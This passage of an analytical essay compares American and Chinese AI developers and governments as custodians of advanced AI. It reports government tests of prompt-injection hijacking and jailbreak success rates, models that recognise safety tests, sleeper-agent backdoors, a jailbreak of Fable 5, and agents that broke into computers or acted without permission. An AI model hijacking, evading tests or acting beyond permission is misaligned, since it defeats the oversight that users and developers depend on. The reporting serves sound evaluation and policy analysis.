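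If leads are this narrow and brief, nobody will be able to dictate terms to the world, and coming second looks much less frightening. Amodei answers that AI could help build its own successors, so a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. The dispute is about how fast a lead would grow. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if military capability jumped very quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up.

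They add that it would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Amodei suggests that AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He isn't sure these would work, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume they wouldn't. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it falls well short of showing that the winner could dominate everyone.

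### Do democracies restrain their rulers better?

China's government already uses technology for repression on a large scale. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office found that China's mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity, which China denies. Police there used a computer system that combined data from checkpoints, phones and other sources to pick out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the system's app in 2019 and found that using an unusual amount of electricity could bring someone under suspicion. Censors keep such information out of the Chinese press.

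More capable AI could make such a system much worse, Amodei points out, because it might carry out cruel orders that human officials sometimes refuse. Even if several countries had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each government could make itself nearly impossible to overthrow.

The argument for the United States doesn't have to assume that American values are superior. Aschenbrenner wrote that he believed in democracy because he didn't know what the right values were. He trusted ways of correcting mistakes, such as competition and experiment. Whoever controls superintelligence will make mistakes, and a free press and elections improve the chance that somebody will notice and fix them.

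A good deal of historical evidence supports the view that the United States is the safer custodian. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a major famine. In China, the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, after officials had exaggerated the harvests and nobody could publish the truth. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. A Chinese engineer who warned colleagues that a model was deceiving its monitors could plausibly be treated the same way.

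One-party states do sometimes change course. China dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, soon after street protests. And democracies can be slow to correct mistakes. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave the evidence to journalists in 2013. Prosecutors charged him with espionage. Congress ended the programme two years after the leak, and did so only because he had been willing to break the law.

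Such delays matter more with advanced AI, which may not allow a second attempt. The United States still has an advantage, since a late correction is better than none, but that advantage would help little if a mistake became permanent within weeks.

The advantage could also shrink. Amodei concedes that some safeguards against the abuse of military and intelligence power are "already gradually eroding in some democracies". This year a federal judge found that the US government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and the White House has influenced who gets the strongest models under unpublished rules. But the judge blocked some of the retaliation, and the public knows about the rules because American journalists reported them.

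Some abuses might be legal. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and estimate how loyal each citizen is. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

The third premise therefore compares democracies and one-party states as they are now, while the conclusion is about what they would be like with superintelligence. AI that made soldiers and officials unnecessary could help an American president seize power too. Democracies start from a better position, but nobody has tested how well their institutions would survive such AI.

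### Would Chinese leadership be so bad?

China's treatment of its own citizens might not show how it would treat everyone else. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, makes this objection. It accepts that China's use of AI to strengthen its hold on its own population would be disturbing, but sees no reason for the United States to fear this unless China is also aggressive abroad.

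For someone in a third country, American foreign policy might look like the greater danger. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and began bombing Iran in February 2026. The voters and courts that protect Americans don't protect the people American forces attack.

But China's restraint is weak evidence about what it would do with overwhelming superiority, which it has never had. It claims Taiwan and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. Amodei also worries that China exports surveillance technology to other autocracies, so its methods could spread without an invasion.

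A more optimistic argument is that superintelligence would make China so rich and its leaders so secure that they would have little reason to mistreat anyone. The Communist Party has already presided over one of the largest reductions in poverty in history. The argument could be right, but the repression in Xinjiang happened while China was growing richer. Rulers who feel secure may become more relaxed, or they may stop caring what people think because they no longer need the public's cooperation.

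It seems right that life under Chinese leadership could be much better than extinction. That weakens the case for taking large risks of losing control of AI to beat China, but it doesn't make the two governments equally good custodians.

### The Manhattan Trap

Even if the first three premises were true, democracies might be wrong to race, because racing has its own dangers. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race would be self-defeating under the same assumptions people use to justify it.

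They start with two of those assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well informed, behave rationally and put their own survival first. If both are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, a state that wants to win has to get past three dangers:

- War. China or Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but that contradicts the second assumption. It could keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, in which case the United States could easily lose.
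- Loss of control. A system that can defeat the armies of great powers can also defeat its owner. And it would bring a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when control is likely to be hardest. Racing leaves less time to solve the problem.
- Power concentration. Whoever controlled the system would have unprecedented power at home as well as abroad. A project that the government rushed and kept secret would also escape public debate, so the race could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

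Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would most like both to hold back, and races only because it expects the other to race. Reliable evidence that the other side is holding back would be enough to stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even if they fully understand the situation.

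This argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who expected a decisive advantage. It works less well against someone who only wants American AI to stay somewhat better than Chinese AI, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

War also seems less likely than their argument suggests. A rival that isn't sure whether a project will succeed has good reason to spy on it or copy it before risking a fight with a nuclear power. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive "distillation", using the outputs of American models to build their own. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was common. Even if the claims are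 true, distillation is a much milder response than an attack on a data centre. But China might react differently if it believed an American company was about to finish such a project.

The trust dilemma also has a weakness, because it depends on what leaders believe. A president who thinks the risk of losing control is a hoax will prefer to win alone, so he faces a prisoner's dilemma. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that allows for this. It has four variables: the gap between the two sides, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists.

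Depending on these, both sides pause, both race, or both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In a fourth outcome, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. In the model, a bigger prize also leaves less room for agreement. Politicians who insist that whoever wins AI wins everything may therefore be making a deal harder to reach.

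Amodei's September plan, as Bauschard explains it, would let democratic countries slow down by as much as their lead over China, but no more. Chip controls would preserve that lead, giving American companies more time to work on safety. But China may see a permanent lead as a threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't agree to a deal that keeps it in second place forever, and that the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

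*AI and nationalism* describes this problem as a security dilemma, in which one country takes a defensive step, another sees it as aggression, and both end up less safe. Amodei's list of the dangers of Chinese AI might be sincere and still lead China to speed up its AI development.

The conclusion also moves from "democracies" to "the United States". Citizens of an allied democracy can't vote in American elections, so they have less of the protection described in the third premise than Americans do. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that even a broad coalition would lack the legitimacy to govern dangers that affect everyone.

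### How American custody looks from China

Chinese officials mostly describe American custody of advanced AI as an attempt to hold other countries back, and rarely discuss whether American elections and courts make the United States a safe custodian. After Amodei's September essay, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, KPBS reported. The commerce ministry said the United States was trying to monopolize the AI industry. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance.

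The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The Decoder, a Western outlet, had used the same comparison three months earlier. Its article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described his June essay as a plan for democracies to wall themselves off from autocracies. The Global Times also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control. Exclusion could have that effect if it kept Chinese developers from learning about accidents elsewhere.

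Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong thinks Americans see the AI contest as requiring absolute victory. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* summarises his view that China should aim for rough parity rather than try to crush its opponent. He believes the outcome will decide whether the world has "universal values" or "plural civilisations". Amodei sees democracies protecting freedom, which Huang regards as one civilisation imposing its values on the others.

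This modesty shouldn't be taken at face value. Di wants China to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, and compares this to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. Scholars in China also can't criticise their government as freely as American writers can criticise theirs, so their essays are better evidence of how China sees the United States than of what China would do with a lead in AI.

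The complaint about hegemony still deserves an answer, because the entente strategy proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* does aim at military superiority. A Chinese reader could understand the essay correctly and still feel threatened by it, but fear of American dominance isn't evidence that Chinese dominance would be better.

### Comparing like with like

People often compare an American company with the Chinese government. In Amodei's September passage, careful American companies try to keep AI under control, while "CCP-associated projects" take risks and could then dominate democracies with AI-driven drones. He is comparing safety researchers with an army, but the United States also has an army, which used Claude while it was bombing Iran.

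The same mistake happens in reverse when Xi Jinping presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI while the Global Times attacks Washington's hegemony. Together they compare generous Chinese companies with an overbearing American government. Amodei's January list is fairer because he ranks the Chinese Communist Party against democratic governments and treats companies separately, though he leaves out Chinese companies.

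The case for democracy is of very little use in comparing companies, since OpenAI does not elect its chief executive and DeepSeek is not a branch of the police. Both need money, chips and talented staff, and both face pressure from competitors. An American company might well be more careful, but the evidence for that would have to come from its own practices.

The comparison clearly favours the United States, at least on accountability and verifiability. American voters can remove a president, and American judges have ruled against a president over AI. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Outsiders can also learn more about American failures, from court records, company filings and the press. This openness is a reason to trust the United States more, even though it makes the country look worse in the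 news than a more secretive one would.

Whether the United States has safer aims than China depends on who is asking. Americans and many Chinese dissidents have good reason to prefer the US government. A Taiwanese citizen and an Iranian citizen might reasonably disagree about which country is more dangerous to them.

Finally, we can compare each country's firms and government as a single system. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese payments company Ant Group, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had halted Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. After the US government tried to punish Anthropic, the company sued the government in March 2026 and was still able to complete the largest share sale on record that November.

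This independence makes it harder for an American president to use companies' AI against the public, but also harder to stop a reckless company. China's leaders could probably order every developer in the country to stop training immediately, whereas Congress has not passed a law that would let anyone do so in the United States. If the main danger is loss of control, this ability favours China, though its leaders would first have to hear about the danger, and their subordinates might be afraid to tell them.

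If the main danger is concentration of power, the American system is safer than China's because companies and government can check each other. The United States could lose much of that advantage by trying too hard to beat China. For example, a president who merged the leading companies into a secret national project would remove one of the main reasons to prefer American custody.

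## How do American and Chinese developers compare in practice?

A country with good courts can still have careless AI companies, so judging whether American developers are more careful than Chinese ones requires looking at how they test and restrict their models. Several groups have tried to measure this, and some have a stake in the answer. The US government, for example, tests Chinese models while trying to help American companies beat Chinese competitors.

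### Grading the companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Staff at the institute, the nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, collected evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, safety benchmarks, press reports and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas. The overall score is an average, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. These are the overall scores from July 2026, with grades in three of the six areas:

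| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | D- | D- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
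| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese ones about 0.7. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is twice the gap between those averages, so the choice of company matters more than the choice of country. Z.ai and Alibaba also did better than Meta on current harms, a category that covers safety benchmarks and real incidents. No company got higher than a D+ for planning for AI that might escape human control.

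Much of the difference comes from what companies publish. All five American companies, but none of the Chinese ones, have published a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, and described deferring entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

A Chinese developer could fairly reply that it obeys binding rules, while American frameworks are promises that companies can withdraw. The index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover political content far more than losing control of a model, so obeying them is a weak safety plan.

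The institute admits that it often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one. It has to assume that official statements are true, and it can't assess how well anyone protects model weights. Its evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before the public learned that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's first place is therefore good evidence that the company explains itself better than its competitors, but weaker evidence that it can control its systems.

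The institute isn't a government and has no obvious reason to favour American companies, but its opinions affect its assessments. It judges companies partly on whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. Among the Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the survey. Six of the seven graders work in North America or Britain, and one works in Beijing. The institute gave the graders a guide to Chinese regulation.

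### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found large differences in how well they resisted hijacking and jailbreaking. In hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those on leading American models. In jailbreaking, a user words a request to get around the model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

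Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The department therefore wanted the evaluation to favor American models. President Trump's AI Action Plan also instructs CAISI to publish evaluations of China's best models, which Lutnick called "adversary AI".

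This is a good reason to look for slanted reporting, but CAISI has also published results that don't suit Lutnick's message. CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, reported that no publicly available hijacking attack worked on that Chinese model. The model also resisted custom-made attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as the closed American ones. The alarming 2025 figures were about DeepSeek at the time and shouldn't be applied to every Chinese developer now.

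GLM-5.2 did less well at preventing misuse. It refused most of the plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused when testers stated no malicious purpose and gave it ten practical tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

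Britain's AI Security Institute joined its American counterpart, CAISI, to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers had switched off some safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't show how often the public versions would have refused. The involvement of a second government makes the result more credible, though Britain is an American ally.

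CAISI's work also shows why we shouldn't rely on a developer's own figures. DeepSeek reported scores that put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI estimated eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and kept some of them private, which makes them harder to train for. The gap doesn't mean DeepSeek lied, because a company can choose to report the tests on which its model does well. American companies grade themselves too. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude scored 94 per cent for political even-handedness, but that score comes from Anthropic's own evaluation.

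Even a neutral evaluator would have trouble with models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that, on one measure of this, Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 per cent, and Claude 4.5 Opus, an American model, nearly 80 per cent. The researchers thought DeepSeek's model scored low because it reasoned less well. If so, tests may become less informative as models improve, and a good safety result for a very capable American model may deserve more suspicion than the same result for a weaker Chinese one.

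### What the models won't say

American and Chinese developers differ most clearly on political censorship. In a peer-reviewed 2026 study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

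Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data could explain the results. If it were the whole explanation, switching from Chinese to English should have made most of the refusals disappear, but it made much less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The gap between the countries also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect. This all suggests that companies censor their models to comply with the rules, though Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove it. (Both declare shares in American technology companies.)

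Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a preprint from September, tested whether models would help people take part in politics. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. They put the requests to four Chinese and four American models in English:

| Models | Setting in China | Setting in another country | Fictional setting |
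|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86% refused | 24% refused | 29% refused |
| American | 23% refused | 0% refused | 0.3% refused |

The Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of a government, compared with 42 per cent of requests to criticise one without organising anyone. This fits earlier research on China's internet censors, who tolerated a good deal of criticism but deleted posts that could bring people together. Liu and colleagues can't say whether regulation, training data or something else caused the pattern.

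A kinder explanation is that the refusals are meant to protect users, since organising even a friendly rally in China can get someone into trouble. That might explain some of the refusals, including those by American models. But it doesn't explain false answers, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese physicist, because believing them makes no one safer.

Counting refusals can also make a model look freer than it is. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models avoided the request without openly refusing in 23 per cent of their answers, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with only 2 per cent in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright but often left out or reframed sensitive material. Testing only in English can also mislead. CAISI found in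 December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

American models have a milder version of the same problem. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten models, most of them American, by requesting flyers and poems criticising governments around the world. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about governments that restrict speech and 14 per cent about those that don't. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a protest flyer about the King of Thailand and mentioned the Thai law against insulting him, although the Board had sent the request from Australia. Meta created and funds the Board, and the study includes Meta's models, so its comparisons between companies deserve more caution than the overall pattern.

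Chinese propaganda also reaches American models through their training data. According to Fortune, a study in *Nature* found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the time. American models are still much more likely than Chinese ones to answer a question about Tiananmen Square.

### What each state can demand

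China's 2023 rules require companies to register their AI services and uphold "core socialist values", and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. The regulator also checks on developers after they register. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which it had companies improve their filters for politically sensitive material.

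China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Lawyers disagree about how much the law obliges a company to do abroad. But a company that wanted to refuse couldn't count on an independent court to protect it.

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleges that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company. The committee exists to oppose the party, so its report is closer to a case against DeepSeek than an impartial finding. But even without a secret arrangement, China's government could ask DeepSeek for data the company holds in China.

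The US government can demand data too. Congress added section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 to let intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a warrant can also cover data an American company stores abroad. A judge has some role in both, but the orders are often secret. A Brazilian whose chats are on an American server also gets much less protection than an American does.

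Washington also has legal powers over the models themselves. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute. It did not need a licensing law to do so. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 emergency law for directing industry in the national interest, might give the government broader powers. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but never did, so no court had to decide whether it does.

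The First Amendment would make it very hard for the US government to impose anything like China's content rules, but the government can still influence developers through what it buys. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", and his administration has some say in what that means. This gives companies a commercial reason to please the president, though they can refuse and still sell to everyone else.

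For a foreigner worried about surveillance, the American and Chinese legal systems are more alike than either government admits. They differ much more on political speech and on whether a company can fight the government. Anthropic has publicly beaten the US government in court at least once.

### What open weights let outsiders check

Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, while the leading American ones are mostly closed. Outsiders can therefore examine Chinese models in ways that American companies rarely allow. CAISI had to test closed American models through cloud services, but it could download GLM-5.2's weights and run the model on its own servers. This meant Z.ai couldn't see the questions or change the model during testing, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests. But a downloaded model lacks any filters that the developer adds to its online service,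 so the results may not match what ordinary users see.

A hospital that runs a Chinese model on its own computers also keeps patients' records from the developer, and the developer can't cut off its access. These benefits are large, and they don't depend on the developer's good intentions or on Chinese law.

The hospital's model still contains whatever the developer trained into it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found that DeepSeek R1 avoids sensitive topics in several languages, and that models distilled from it (trained on its outputs) do too. This suggests that the censorship is in the weights and not only in filters on DeepSeek's website.

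Further training can sometimes remove censorship from a Chinese model. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Whether censorship carries over may depend on which answers the new model learns from, so a hospital that wants an uncensored model would have to test the one it has.

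Censorship is relatively easy to test for, because testers know which questions to ask. A hidden behaviour is much harder to find. The models in *Sleeper Agents* would have passed any test that never mentioned the year 2024. Having the weights helps, since researchers can run as many tests as they like and study the model's internal workings, but nobody can yet read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Closed American models could also have hidden behaviours, and outsiders can't inspect their weights at all.

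Running a model locally doesn't stop others from attacking it either. If the hospital lets an AI agent read its email and use the internet, a stranger could still hijack the agent. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents stole users' login details, and they could have done so even if they were running locally.

Open weights also make misuse harder to prevent. CAISI points out that people who run a model themselves can remove its refusals, however well it resists jailbreaks. If GLM-5.2 turns out to be dangerous, Z.ai can publish a safer version but can't take back the old one. OpenAI or Anthropic could withdraw a closed model the same day or ban a user who is planning an attack. Releasing a model's weights thus reduces the developer's power over its users, and also anyone's power over a malicious user.

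### How the developers do on the four tests

The leading American companies are more competent at preventing misuse. They test more thoroughly, and their models refuse more dangerous requests. It isn't clear that they are better at keeping control of their own systems, given what several of them did in 2026. The Future of Life Institute mentions an incident at Alibaba in which an AI agent acted without permission, and its reviewers thought Alibaba handled it properly. A Chinese company that has reported no break-ins may have had none, or may not have looked for them. Nobody has published a fair comparison of how often developers in the two countries lose control of their agents or how well they guard unreleased weights.

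Studies of censorship suggest that Chinese models serve the Communist Party's interests on political subjects more than American models serve the US government's. Chinese developers may not share the party's aims, since the law gives them little choice. Outside politics, companies in both countries mostly seem to want customers and to be among the leaders in AI. The index also records that American developers have dropped earlier bans on military work. US officials accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting the Chinese army, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny. There is very little public evidence about what any developer would do if its government asked it to build a secret loyalty into its models.

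Chinese developers are more accountable to their government, which can keep a product off the market, while American developers are more accountable to courts, journalists and their own staff. The American kind of accountability is more useful to outsiders, but it is still patchy, because only two of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy.

Neither country's developers are clearly easier to check. American companies publish more about how they work, while several Chinese companies publish the models themselves. A researcher in Nairobi can read more about Anthropic's safety procedures than about Z.ai's, but she can run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on her own computers and test almost anything about its behaviour. She can't see either company's full training data, and she would have to take Anthropic's word that it follows its procedures.

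## Can other countries rely on American or Chinese AI?

Most countries have no company that can build the most capable AI models. Their hospitals, banks and ministries use models from the United States or China, or settle for weaker ones. A country that relies on foreign AI could lose access to it, and the supplier could misuse the country's data. Opinion polls give some idea of how worried people are, but they don't measure whether suppliers deserve trust.

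### What the polls say

In 2025 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own country, according to Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports medians of 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

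In India, 89 per cent of people trusted their own country to regulate AI, but in Greece only 22 per cent did. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while distrust was more common than trust in most of the European countries. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their own country and 47 per cent did not. More Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans trusted China than distrusted it, but only 7 per cent of Japanese adults trusted it.

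Trust in a country to regulate AI seems to depend largely on whether people like that country in general. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the figures were 55 and 21 per cent. Few of these people are likely to have studied either country's AI rules, so their answers are weak evidence of how good those rules are.

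Pew asked about regulating AI, not about owning it or supplying it to others. The EU did well in the survey and has a detailed AI law, but it has no frontier AI company. A Kenyan could think the US government writes sensible rules without wanting it to decide which models Kenyan hospitals may use.

In 2026 Pew asked the same questions in 12 other countries, most of them middle-income. This time a median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU (Pew Research Center, *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, 2026). Pew surveyed different countries in 2025, and people in middle-income countries tend to like China more, so the results don't show that China has overtaken the others since then.

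But general opinion has moved against the United States. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Miner, 2026) reports that China now has the better image in most of the 36 countries surveyed. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Schulman, 2026) found that fewer people also call the United States a reliable partner. Pew finished its AI survey on 13 May 2026, a month before Washington gave people in other countries a more specific reason to doubt American AI.

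### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

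The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On 26 June it let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the letter quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

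### How using a model became an export

Export law mostly deals with goods and knowledge that leave the country. But under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a French engineer is working in Boston on a temporary visa and a colleague shows her controlled source code, that counts as an export to France. The rule would stop applying to her if she became a US citizen or a lawful permanent resident.

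The Commerce Department can privately impose a licence requirement on a single company, effective immediately, by sending an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used these letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never issued one this broad. One regulation the letter cited concerns military intelligence work for countries such as Russia and China, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but the order treated a British doctor the same as a Russian intelligence officer.

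It isn't clear that using a model counts as an export. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. The essay in Harvard Law Review points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on deemed exports don't cover the version of a program that runs on people's computers, even though people can sometimes work out the source code from it.

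The law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers the order legally more plausible than the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. But in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, because those controls hadn't traditionally covered it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

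These doubts don't help other countries much. Anthropic complied within hours, and a foreign hospital that loses access to a model can't wait for an American court to decide whether it should have kept that access.

### Was the danger real?

The government imposed the export controls after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to a usable cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

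There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's case that if officials think a jailbreak gives foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. A warning period would also give hackers time to use the jailbreak. The Next Web, relying on anonymous sources, reported that the government may have feared a group linked to China would do so.

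Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tried the exploit on eight other models, including much weaker ones, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company didn't object to the government having the power to block dangerous models, but it wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for using that power.

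Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but others agreed with the company. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders without a good reason. The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. Anthropic did find something to fix, though, and trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

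The order therefore looks like an overreaction to a real but minor flaw. That is worse for a country that depends on American models than a sensible response to a serious threat would be, because minor flaws are common. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak.

### How allies reacted

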